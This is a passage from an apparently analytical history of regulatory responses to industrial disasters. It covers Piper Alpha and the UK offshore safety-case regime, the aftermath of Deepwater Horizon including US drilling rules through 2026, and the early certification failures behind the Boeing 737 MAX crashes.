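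The government's inspectors visited the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, a few weeks before the fire. According to Vielvoye (1990), who summarised the inquiry's report for an oil industry journal, Cullen judged these visits "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". The inspectors sampled equipment and reported the defects they found, but did not ask whether the permit system worked or whether the company would know if it stopped working. Occidental's managers did not know whether the system worked either, because they took the lack of complaints to mean that all was well.

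Frank Dobson, the opposition spokesman, told the Commons that the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations and that nine of its 46 safety posts were vacant. Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled since 1980, to 60, and that private certifying bodies also did a great deal of checking. Cullen agreed that the department was short of staff, but he doubted "in a fundamental sense" whether this type of inspection could ever assess how an operator managed safety. Hiring more inspectors to do the same work would therefore not have fixed the main fault.

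### The rules before the fire

The North Sea safety rules in force in 1988 were largely the result of an earlier disaster. In December 1965 the drilling rig Sea Gem collapsed off the English coast, killing 13 men. Parliament passed a law on offshore installations in 1971, and through the 1970s ministers used it to issue detailed, mostly prescriptive regulations on construction, life-saving equipment, firefighting and other matters. The Department of Energy enforced most of them, the Department of Transport was responsible for standby vessels, and certifying bodies approved structures.

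The Department of Energy also had the job of getting oil and gas out of the North Sea, on which the British economy heavily depended. An independent committee under J. H. Burgoyne examined this arrangement and recommended in 1980 that a single government agency oversee offshore safety and that the rules set goals. The majority thought that, on balance, the Department of Energy should keep the work. Two trade union members dissented and wanted to give it to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated safety at onshore workplaces. The government followed the majority.

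Dobson said in 1990 that virtually nothing had come of the committee's other proposals in the eight years before the fire, while one Conservative backbencher thought the response had been "rather reasonable". Either way, the Burgoyne report shows that goal-setting rules and a single regulator were taken seriously in official circles long before 1988.

Wakeham told the Commons that Cullen had found no evidence that the department put production before safety, and that the case for moving the safety work elsewhere did not rest on a lack of independence. The Kemeny Commission, by contrast, criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for nurturing its industry. The department was responsible for both production and safety, and may still have given safety too few resources without deciding to. The vacant posts are consistent with that, but the department's failures of method are better documented.

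### Models on shore and in Norway

British factories had gone through a similar change after June 1974, when a temporary pipe failed at a chemical works at Flixborough in Lincolnshire and the escaping vapour exploded, killing 28 people. A new Health and Safety at Work Act was already before Parliament, following a report by a committee under Lord Robens, who had argued that detailed safety laws encouraged people to leave safety to the inspectors. Flixborough raised a more specific concern, that one site could hold enough dangerous material to cause a catastrophe. The government appointed an expert committee on such sites, which recommended requiring their operators to identify the hazards and show how they controlled them.

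Binding rules took ten years and were prompted by an accident abroad. A release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy in 1976 led to a European directive in 1982, which Britain put into effect with the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations of 1984. Companies with the most dangerous sites then had to send HSE a written report on what could go wrong and how they would prevent it. This requirement applied to a large chemical works in Scotland but not to an oil platform. The notes to a 1991 article, *The United Kingdom Offshore Safety Regime*, link Cullen's leading recommendation to these onshore rules.

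Norway had already moved in the same direction offshore. In March 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed oil workers, lost a leg in a storm and capsized, killing 123 people. A fatigue crack had broken one of the braces that held the leg. Norwegian regulators had already begun to make companies responsible for checking their own compliance, known as internal control, and after the accident they pushed harder for it. In 1981 they issued guidelines telling operators to analyse the risk of major accidents when designing new platforms, and a 1985 petroleum law strengthened the legal basis for internal control. Like the later British system, Norway's made companies investigate their own hazards, but its regulator did not formally accept or reject a single document for each platform, as HSE later would.

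Several groups pushed for these ideas once the inquiry began. Labour and the trade unions wanted HSE to take over. The United Kingdom Offshore Operators Association had itself proposed a single regulator and formal safety assessments to the inquiry, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*. Companies had reason to support such a system because it would let them choose their own safety measures instead of having to fit new equipment to old rules. They had also just seen another operator lose a platform, with an insurance claim that one MP put at £1.4 billion. This fits Kingdon's account closely, since the policy entrepreneurs brought remedies that were years old.

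### The Cullen inquiry

The government announced a public inquiry the day after the fire and named Cullen as its chairman within a week. It changed some rules before he reported. Regulations in 1989 gave offshore workers the right to elect safety representatives. Others required operators to fit emergency shutdown valves to their pipelines, or move existing ones to safer positions, by 31 December 1990. Twelve days before that deadline, a minister told Parliament that operators had fitted more than 134 valves (Hansard, 1990). Operators had asked for temporary exemptions for 53 valves, and the department had granted 25, on condition that they took other precautions, such as lowering the pressure.

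Cullen's inquiry heard evidence for 180 days. His report came out on 12 November 1990 with 106 recommendations, and Wakeham accepted all of them that day. They included lifeboat places for 150 percent of the crew, a smoke hood for each worker, and a way of locking and tagging isolated valves in every permit system. Operators would have to show that they had dealt adequately with the danger from their pipelines, but Cullen did not call for an immediate requirement to fit seabed valves, which the local MP Frank Doran had urged eight days after the fire.

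Cullen's main recommendation was that safety rules should state objectives instead of imposing solutions, as many then did. He thought rules that imposed solutions fell behind technology and could lead companies to care more about compliance than about safety. The Kemeny Commission had made much the same criticism, and Britain now changed its law to address it.

Cullen's proposed regime relied on the safety case, a document in which an operator argues from evidence that its system is acceptably safe for a given use. The operator would write the safety case, follow it and audit its own compliance, and the regulator would test the argument and the audits. Cullen kept detailed rules where he thought them necessary, and he wanted a single regulator with a specialist inspectorate inside the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Responsibility for offshore safety moved to HSE in April 1991.

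Ministers and the opposition disagreed about the workers' role in offshore safety. In the Commons debate of March 1991 (Hansard, 1991), Labour members described contract workers who feared that asking about safety would put the words "not required back" on their files. They wanted unions to appoint the safety representatives. Wakeham asked for evidence of victimisation and said that election by the whole workforce was fairer, since few offshore workers belonged to a union. Cullen thought that union appointment "could be of some benefit" but did not recommend changing the 1989 rules. The dispute mattered for safety because regulators depend on the people who use a permit system for much of what they need to know about it.

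### What an operator had to submit

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1992) applied to every fixed platform and mobile rig in British waters. For a working platform, their schedules required scale diagrams, the maximum number of people on board, descriptions of the pipelines that could cause a major accident, and details of how the operator would detect fire and gas and protect people from them. The operator also had to state performance standards and list any remedial work still to do.

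The operator had to use these particulars to show that its management system was adequate to meet its legal duties on health and safety. It also had to show that it had reduced, or would reduce, the risk to people from major accidents to the lowest level that was reasonably practicable. In British law, "reasonably practicable" means that a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. Operators supported their claims about risk with quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how often each type of accident will happen and how many people it will kill.

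HSE's Offshore Safety Division assessed each case and could accept or refuse it. Assessors recorded their objections in numbered notes. Operators had to resolve problems raised in Level 1 notes before acceptance, while those in Level 2 notes might prevent it. By the end of March 1995, assessors had issued 13 Level 1 notes and 575 Level 2 notes, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). In a sample of notes, almost 45 percent concerned engineering, another 40 percent hazard analysis, and only 15 percent management systems, where the first failures on Piper Alpha had occurred. Operators responded by installing new equipment, repeating risk assessments and improving the fire protection of escape routes.

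The regulations came into force on 31 May 1993, almost five years after the fire. Operators of existing installations had until 30 November 1993 to submit a safety case. HSE later counted 216 cases, all submitted on time, though a minister told Parliament at the time that there were 215 and that one had been delayed on its way from Norway. Operators could keep working until 30 November 1995 while HSE assessed the cases. After that date it was an offence to run an installation without an accepted case. Operators also broke the law if they departed from their accepted case.

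The response lag for the central reform was therefore nearly seven and a half years, compared with two and a half for the shutdown valves. The government had a full set of recommendations after 28 months. Much of the remaining time was spent drafting regulations, building up an inspectorate that could judge the documents, and letting companies write them.

### Did the platforms become safer?

HSE commissioned Aberdeen University to survey the industry in early 1995, before the last deadline. The researchers estimated that companies had spent or committed £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion since 1988 in response to the disaster and the Cullen report. They attributed £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion of this to the Safety Case Regulations, which was near the bottom of HSE's forecast range. Companies could quantify less than £20 million of benefits so far, although all of them thought the real benefits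 were much larger.

HSE also compared the risk before and after the planned improvements in 13 safety cases that contained enough figures to do so. The expected number of deaths on those installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a drop of about 70 percent. These figures come from the operators' own models and treat planned work as finished, and three old platforms account for 82 percent of the drop. The result suggests that the exercise found serious problems on some ageing platforms, but it cannot show how much safer the North Sea as a whole became.

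The survey also shows how hard it is to separate the effects of the regulations from other influences. Nine of 21 companies said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Of the other twelve, ten named the Cullen report as the main influence. Some managers thought the shock of the disaster had mattered most. Companies had also made changes before 1993 because they knew the regulations were coming. The regulations were proposed by the report, which was itself a response to the deaths, so it hardly makes sense to consider their effects separately. Several large companies were also adopting new management methods throughout their businesses for reasons unrelated to Piper Alpha.

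Managers broadly supported the new regime but complained about paperwork, and drilling companies doubted that rules written for large production platforms suited their rigs. Of 1,102 offshore workers who returned a questionnaire, 72 percent felt more confident that risks were being managed or reduced. Almost one in four thought that a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, and few had helped prepare one. Workers who do not know that the document contains their employer's own commitments are poorly placed to notice when the employer fails to meet them.

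Deaths are a poor measure of the regime. *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, an article from the mid-1990s, points out that rare disasters dominate the North Sea's fatality figures. British waters had seen no platform fire on the scale of Piper Alpha before 1988, so the absence of one since is weak evidence that the regime works. Oil and gas leaks are a more useful measure because they are common and any of them could start such a fire, and Cullen recommended a database of them. HSE's records show that operators reported more than a hundred major or significant leaks a year in the late 1990s and 61 in 2008–09, but 85 the next year. The long decline is evidence of improvement, but the records begin only in 1992, so nobody can compare them with the years before the fire. Much of the fall also came after 2000, when every platform already had an accepted safety case and HSE and the industry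 were working specifically to reduce leaks.

HSE itself produced the harshest evidence. Between 2004 and 2007 its inspectors examined how companies maintained safety-critical equipment on nearly 100 installations, and in November 2007 they reported that the plant was often in poor condition. Performance varied widely, even between platforms of the same company. Some managers excused corroded equipment as not safety-critical, although its failure could have disabled safety-critical equipment. Senior managers were not using the information they had well. HSE had accepted safety cases for all these installations. Cullen had criticised Occidental for having good procedures on paper but not checking whether anyone followed them, and the new regime had not corrected that weakness across the industry. It had at least produced a regulator that looked for the problem and published its findings.

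### What remains of the regime

The 1992 regulations lasted until April 2006, when the *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* replaced them. Cases that HSE had already accepted remained valid, subject to transitional rules. Operators no longer had to resubmit a case every three years. A case now lasted for the life of the installation, and the operator had to review it thoroughly at least every five years. This addressed the old complaint about paperwork, and gave HSE fewer scheduled opportunities to re-examine the whole case.

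The next revision, in July 2015, implemented a European directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon blowout. It extended the safety case to cover major environmental damage, and HSE now shares oversight with the government's offshore environmental regulator. Britain kept these rules after leaving the European Union. The current version of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) dates from 6 April 2026. An operator in British waters still needs an accepted safety case before it can run a platform.

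## Deepwater Horizon, 2010

The Deepwater Horizon was a floating rig that BP had hired to drill the Macondo well, 49 miles off the coast of Louisiana in water 5,000 feet deep. On the evening of 20 April 2010 the crew was preparing to plug the well so that BP could return to it later. The cement at the bottom had failed to seal it. A pressure test showed signs of the fault, but the men in charge dismissed the readings. The crew then began to replace the heavy drilling mud, whose weight held back the oil and gas, with seawater. Gas rushed up to the rig and exploded. Eleven men died, and the rig sank two days later.

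A blowout preventer, a tall stack of valves and steel rams, sat on the seabed to stop such an escape. Its last line of defence was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. But the pipe had buckled and lay off centre, and the blades did not cut fully through it. Oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. *Deep Water* (2011), the official report to the president, put the total at nearly 5 million barrels. From late May, under pressure from Congress, BP streamed live video of the leak, and news channels ran it for weeks.

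President Barack Obama appointed the seven-member National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in January 2011. It blamed avoidable mistakes by BP, by Halliburton, which supplied the cement, and by Transocean, which owned the rig. It listed nine decisions that had raised the risk, all of which had a safer alternative and seven of which saved time.

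Transocean had a close call in December 2009, when gas burst up a North Sea well while the crew of another of its rigs was replacing mud with seawater. They shut the well in time. Transocean prepared a presentation on the lessons but never showed it to the crew of the Deepwater Horizon. Davis-Besse had been a similar near miss before Three Mile Island.

### The Minerals Management Service

The regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds, and enforced safety rules. The National Commission concluded that mixing these jobs "led inevitably to internal tensions and a confusion of goals". Politicians wanted the revenue and companies wanted quick permits, so the agency often put production first. Its budget for leasing and regulation fell or stayed flat over two decades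 while deepwater production boomed. In 2010 it had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 production facilities in the Gulf.

Under several presidents, officials at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) proposed requiring each company to run a documented safety and environmental management system that covered its contractors as well as its own staff. The industry objected, and the agency did not adopt the requirement until after the blowout. Officials also wanted companies to report more of their accidents so that the agency could spot trends. The White House budget office agreed with the industry's objections to the cost, and MMS dropped the plan. American law therefore did not require companies to report uncontrolled releases of oil and gas or near misses. Even so, the National Commission counted 79 reported losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009.

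### What the Interior Department did without Congress

On 27 May 2010 Obama announced a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, which idled 33 rigs. A federal judge in New Orleans blocked it in June as too broad. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar issued a new order in July and lifted it on 12 October.

Two days later the department's Drilling Safety Rule took effect. It required professional engineers to certify designs for a well's casing and cement, and independent experts to confirm that a rig's shear rams could cut the pipe in use. The rule came less than six months after the blowout because the department used an emergency procedure that skipped the usual round of public comment. On 15 October the department published its long-delayed rule on safety management systems, which turned a voluntary industry guideline into a legal requirement. Companies had until November 2011 to comply. The episode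 fits Kingdon's theory well, since officials had already prepared the remedy and the blowout removed the opposition.

The department also had leverage over every company that wanted to drill, because it would not approve new deepwater wells unless the operator could show it had access to equipment for capping a blowout on the seabed. Such equipment had hardly existed in April. Four large oil companies announced in July that they would build it, and in February 2011 the department issued the first permit for a well of the kind affected by the halt. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's pause on new licences had given utilities a similar reason to act quickly.

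Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in May 2010. A separate office took over revenue collection that October. A year later, Interior split the rest into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which handles leasing and environmental reviews, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). The National Commission called the plan a significant improvement but wanted more protection from political pressure. It asked Congress to create an independent safety agency within Interior, with a technically qualified director serving a term of five or six years and a budget paid for by industry fees.

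The rule that dealt most directly with the failed equipment came last. BSEE published its well control rule, *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016), on 29 April 2016, and most of it took effect on 28 July, more than six years after the blowout. The Deepwater Horizon's blades had failed because the pipe was off-centre. Operators had until 1 May 2023, thirteen years after the blowout, to fit shear rams that could centre a pipe before cutting it.

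### Why Congress acted in 1990 and not in 2010

The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil in Alaska in March 1989 and killed nobody. Seventeen months later the Oil Pollution Act became law, with no votes against the final text in either chamber. It required double hulls on new tankers and phased out most single-hulled ones by 2015. It also raised the limits on what polluters had to pay, required plans for responding to spills, and allowed the first spending from a trust fund that Congress had created in 1986.

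The Macondo well released almost twenty times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez. On 30 July 2010 the House of Representatives passed a reform bill, by 209 votes to 193, that would have written the break-up of the Minerals Management Service into law and removed the cap on an oil company's liability for damages. The Senate never voted on it or on its own version. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 had set the cap at $75 million on top of the full cost of the clean-up. It stayed in the statute, and the Interior Department has since raised it only for inflation. In July 2012 Congress passed the RESTORE Act, which sent 80 percent of the civil penalties from the spill to the Gulf region but did not change how companies drill.

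The policy-window account explains the different responses to the Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon spills first by how close Congress already was to agreeing on remedies. By 1989 much of the remaining disagreement in Congress over oil-spill law was about whether federal law should override the states' liability rules, which were often stricter. The House had tended to favour overriding them, and senators from coastal states had refused. After the Exxon Valdez spill, overriding Alaska's law would have been very hard to defend, and the House gave way. The public anger that Birkland describes could end the long deadlock quickly because so little remained to settle. In 2010 the House bill combined reform of MMS with changes to liability, onshore leasing and conservation funding, and senators had not spent years narrowing their differences over any of it. Even some Democrats from oil states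 feared unlimited liability would drive smaller drillers out of the Gulf.

The politics also differed. In 1989 the companies resisting the bill owned tankers, and few voters depended on single-hulled ships. Offshore drilling provides jobs and public revenue along much of the Gulf coast, and the drilling halt had put some of the spill's victims out of work. The National Commission met rig workers facing foreclosure. Drilling had also become a partisan issue. Three weeks before the blowout, Obama had offered to open more of the seabed to drilling, partly to win Republican votes for a climate bill, and the spill ended that bargain.

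The opportunity to pass stricter safety laws then ended. BP stopped the flow on 15 July, two weeks before the House voted. Senators left for their summer recess, and Republicans won the House in November, so Congress had little interest in the National Commission's proposals when the commission delivered them in January.

Another explanation, which doesn't depend on policy windows, is that American parties were much further apart in 2010 than in 1989. The two explanations are hard to separate with only two spills. Legal authority probably mattered too. In 1989 anyone who wanted action had to go to Congress, because only Congress could change liability or open the trust fund. In 2010 the Interior Department could issue most of the safety rules itself, which reduced the pressure on Congress. The higher liability cap, the industry-funded budget and the protected safety agency all needed a statute,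 and they lapsed.

### The European directive of 2013

The European Union also tightened its offshore rules, although the blowout had not happened in its waters. The European Commission reviewed member states' rules in 2010 and in October 2011 proposed a regulation that would have applied directly in every country. Britain and the industry objected that this would disrupt a system that already worked. In June 2013 the EU instead adopted Directive 2013/30/EU, which left each country to write its own law. Operators must submit a report on major hazards and have it accepted before they start work. Governments must keep the safety regulator separate from the officials who license production, with some latitude for countries that have only a few platforms. Companies are liable for environmental damage across all of a member state's offshore waters, whereas the older law covered only waters near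 the coast.

EU member states had until July 2015 to put the directive into law, and existing installations had until July 2018 to comply. The directive took effect more slowly than the first American rules, but it went further on regulatory independence and hazard reports. Most of its content came from the North Sea, where the safety case had been in use for twenty years. The Gulf disaster's main role was to prompt the EU to extend that approach to countries such as Italy and Romania.

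### Why the United States did not adopt the safety case

The National Commission also drew on the North Sea model. It wanted operators in very deep water, difficult geology or the Arctic to write a full safety case, on top of stronger prescriptive rules. The Interior Department did not adopt the safety case requirement. It made the safety management system compulsory, added independent audits in 2013, and wrote detailed equipment rules. Operators in US waters must have a management system and let auditors examine it, but they do not have to persuade the regulator that the remaining risk at each installation is acceptable.

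American regulators chose a management-system rule over a safety case for several reasons. Only the management-system rule was ready. Safety cases need skilled people to assess them, and an agency with one inspector for every fifty-odd platforms had few engineers to spare. Britain's own change had been slow, even under a government that controlled Parliament. Britain's test of what is "reasonably practicable" also leaves a great deal to the regulator's judgement, and American companies and campaigners regularly challenge regulators' judgements in court.

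Some critics of the oil industry also opposed adopting British-style safety cases. Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, argued in 2011 that they were too secretive, tolerated too much risk and needed more government resources than the United States would provide. Findings by Britain's own regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, on corroded North Sea equipment lend her some support. Her argument is weaker against the National Commission's version, which would have kept the prescriptive rules as a minimum.

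The industry, too, made only part of the recommended change. The National Commission wanted an equivalent of the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and insisted that it be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's lobbying and standards body. Companies founded the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 but placed it inside the API.

### The well control rule from 2016 to 2026

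The 2016 rule is an unusually clear test of whether stricter regulation lasts, because three later administrations have reopened it. President Donald Trump ordered a review in April 2017, a year after publication. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019) revised or added to 71 of the rule's 342 provisions. The bureau reversed some of those changes in August 2023 under President Joe Biden. Trump's second administration proposed undoing part of that reversal in February 2026.

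| Requirement | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the blowout preventer must be able to seal the well | At all times | When oil, gas or water flows in from the rock | At all times, with stated exceptions | Same as 2023 |
| Who checks the equipment | A body approved by BSEE | An independent third party | An independent third party that sends BSEE its qualifications | Same as 2023; proposal to send them only on request |
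| Deadline for investigating a failure | Finish within 120 days | Start within 120 days | Start within 90 days | Same as 2023; proposal to return to 120 |
| Who receives failure reports | BSEE | A third party, if BSEE names one | Both | Same as 2023; proposal to drop BSEE's copy |
| Pressure tests | Every 14 days | 14 days, or 21 with a monitoring plan | Same as 2019 | Same as 2019 |
| What remotely operated vehicles must do to the shear rams | Open and close them | Close them | Open and close them | Same as 2023 |
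| Monitoring the well from shore | Detailed requirements | Fewer requirements | Same as 2019 | Same as 2019 |

In 2019 BSEE said that its revision of the safety rules removed unnecessary burdens while maintaining safety. It had compared every change with 424 recommendations from 26 reports on the disaster and found no conflict. In 2023 BSEE stated that the same revision had "weakened certain safety provisions". No accident on the scale of Deepwater Horizon had occurred since the revision. The bureau cited operators' experience and data on equipment failures, but the change of president explains the timing better.

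The most important clause is probably the one on sealing the well. The 2019 wording made this duty depend on an inflow from the rock, so an operator could argue about whether an inflow had occurred or which conditions it had to plan for. The 2023 wording restored the general duty to seal the well at pressures up to the highest that the operator expects at the wellhead. That wording was still in the Code of Federal Regulations on 11 August 2026, under *What are the general requirements for BOP systems and system components?* (BOP stands for blowout preventer).

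Other parts of the 2019 relaxation outlived Biden's revision. The Code of Federal Regulations section *What are the BOP system testing requirements?* still allows operators to test every 21 days if they monitor the equipment continuously with sensors, track recurring faults and send BSEE quarterly data. A company could reasonably argue that this is safer than an extra test, since testing also wears the equipment. Dropping the requirement for approved verification bodies is harder to defend. Under the 2016 rule, BSEE was to approve the organizations that could check the equipment, but since 2019 operators have chosen their own.

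Biden's revision also added requirements to the rule. According to Offshore's *New Final Well Control Rule takes effect in October*, existing floating facilities must meet the requirement for two shear rams when they replace an entire surface blowout preventer. BSEE must receive test results within 72 hours if its staff cannot attend the test.

BSEE estimated in the Federal Register (2026) that the February 2026 proposal would save the whole industry $434,412 over ten years, far less than the cost of drilling one deepwater well. The bureau argued that reporting to both BSEE and a third party is redundant, and that the extra thirty days would spare operators from hauling equipment to the surface too early. The counterargument is that a regulator learns about faults from such reports, and MMS lacked that kind of information before 2010. Interior had not put the proposal into force by mid-August.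 In June it had updated the rule to the 2018 edition of the API's standard for this equipment, according to NIST's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), an entry in a federal database of standards.

Even Trump's officials have not tried to return to the rules of 2009. The drilling and management-system rules of 2010 remain, and BSEE's regulatory agenda (2025) included a plan to update the management-system rules with a newer industry guideline and cybersecurity requirements. Regulation therefore remains stricter than before the disaster, though less so than the surviving clauses suggest, because waivers let operators depart from a requirement without a rule change. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* notes reports that the bureau had granted 1,700 waivers before it changed the text in 2019. Some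 waivers allow equipment that is just as safe, so the number alone does not show how many of them mattered.

The stricter rules that followed a near miss may prove less durable. Shell's troubled drilling campaigns in the Alaskan Arctic in 2012 and 2015 led to a separate rule for Arctic exploration in 2016. In August 2026 the department proposed loosening the rule's requirements on relief rigs, containment equipment and live monitoring, according to gCaptain's *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*.

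### The agency reunited

The break-up of MMS lasted less than fifteen years. The Interior Department announced in April 2026 that it would merge the leasing and safety bureaus, and Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on 10 July. The department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* leaves the revenue office separate, so the new agency will not have all of MMS's conflicts. But the officials who lease the seabed and those who enforce safety rules there now answer to one director, as they did between the blowout and October 2011.

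The department argues that two bureaus duplicated managers, computer systems and support staff, and that investigators traced the disaster mainly to failures by companies, "not organizational deficiencies within the former MMS". It also says the stricter rules are now firmly in place. The National Commission did blame the companies for the blowout itself, but it devoted a large part of its recommendations to the agency's structure, because it thought a regulator under pressure to lease and permit quickly would be slow to write and enforce rules. Having written rules does not remove that concern, particularly while the same department is revising them. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that people who investigated the old regulator have warned that the merger could harm oversight.

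Burgum could merge BOEM and BSEE by order because Salazar had split MMS by order, and Congress never passed the statute that would have protected a separate safety agency. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces New Agency Unifying BOEM and BSEE* (2026) lists conflicts of interest and poor oversight among the reasons for dissolving MMS.

Staffing may matter more than how the two bureaus are organised. Together they employed about 1,500 people under Biden and about 1,000 in 2026, according to Saving Seafood (2026), a fishing-industry news site, and the administration wants further cuts while it expands leasing and starts an offshore mining programme. The department says it carries out more than 12,000 inspections a year. Burgum's order requires the new director to expand and modernise them and to report on the results by July 2027.

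## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months because of the same fault. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, thirteen minutes after leaving Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, and all 157 died. Between the crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, estimated how many more accidents the fault would cause and let the aircraft keep flying. The MAX is a better test than Three Mile Island of what a regulator does with a warning it has received and studied, because the warning from Davis-Besse before that accident never reached anyone with the power to act.

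The MAX was a new version of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines and their position on the wing changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. The MAX had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one.

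On both flights, the angle-of-attack sensor feeding MCAS, an automated flight-control function, gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots pulled it up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than twenty times on the Lion Air flight.

The same Lion Air aircraft had nearly crashed the day before. A mechanic had just fitted a refurbished sensor, and it triggered MCAS on the next flight. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain's log entry listed the warnings he had seen but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know how their colleagues had saved the aircraft.

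### How MCAS passed certification

Engineers who certify an airliner classify its possible failures by severity. More severe failures must be rarer, and no single fault may cause a catastrophe. Boeing did not classify a false activation of MCAS as catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. That assumption allowed Boeing to make MCAS depend on one sensor.

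Boeing had evidence that pilots might take longer than the four seconds assumed in FAA guidance to respond to a false activation of the MCAS flight-control software. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in November 2012, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that the company had given it to the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

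Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA made pilots of the older 737 train in a simulator before they flew the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

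In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a change that made the design more dangerous by letting MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a component failed. One of the two managers, the MAX's chief project engineer, later told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

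A cockpit alert that compares the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors might have helped pilots notice a faulty one, but it did not work on more than 80 percent of MAX aircraft because the software had tied it to an optional display. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and did not tell the airlines before the Lion Air crash.

A 2009 accident had already shown the danger of relying on one sensor. That February, a Turkish Airlines 737 of the previous generation crashed near Amsterdam, killing nine people. One faulty altimeter had caused the automatic throttle to cut the engines' power, and the crew noticed too late.

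The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and judged Boeing severely, but their account of the design relies largely on Boeing's emails and test records and interviews with the managers involved. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. They may well be right, and the staff thought this compliance was the best evidence that the regulations needed to change.

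### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA does not have the staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets employees paid by the manufacturer approve some of the work on its behalf. The FAA had done this for decades, and from 2009 Boeing chose these employees itself under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* notes that Congress has encouraged such delegation. The FAA handed over more of the work as the MAX programme went on. By November 2016, Boeing's representatives were responsible for 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

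Several of the representatives knew of or suspected the faults. One asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, another raised concerns about bad sensor data, which colleagues dismissed. At least four knew about the ten-second test. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Staying silent did not always break a rule, but the FAA was relying on the representatives to watch for problems inside the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied reported "undue pressure".

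Defenders of delegation usually argue that the FAA would need far more staff and money without it. Dan Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Company engineers also know the design better than any outsider can. A committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and should be kept, with improvements. Because FAA staff also approved the deletion of MCAS from the manual, the MAX is a weaker argument against delegation itself than against letting the company decide which facts the regulator hears.

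Before the crashes, Congress had been loosening aircraft certification. On 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, President Trump signed a law that both chambers had passed by large majorities. It added a section to Title 49 of the U.S. Code, on transportation, that required the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions in a company's approved manual, unless an inspection or investigation later gave the agency a safety reason to limit them. The law cannot have caused the crashes, because the FAA had certified the MAX in March 2017, but it shows what Congress wanted before them. Because certification was getting looser, unlike nuclear regulation before Three Mile Island, the later tightening is much easier to attribute to the crashes.

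### Between the crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that essentially told pilots to flip the two switches if a false sensor reading caused the nose to drop. The directive did not mention MCAS. Many pilots learned they had been flying with the system only when Boeing named it in a message to airlines a few days later.

According to FlightGlobal, an FAA risk assessment completed on 3 December projected 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if the fault was not corrected. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reports that the projection assumed 4,800 aircraft and about 45 years of service. That works out to one fatal crash roughly every three years. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House Transportation Committee, said he knew of no other certified airliner with a forecast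 that high, and that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer.

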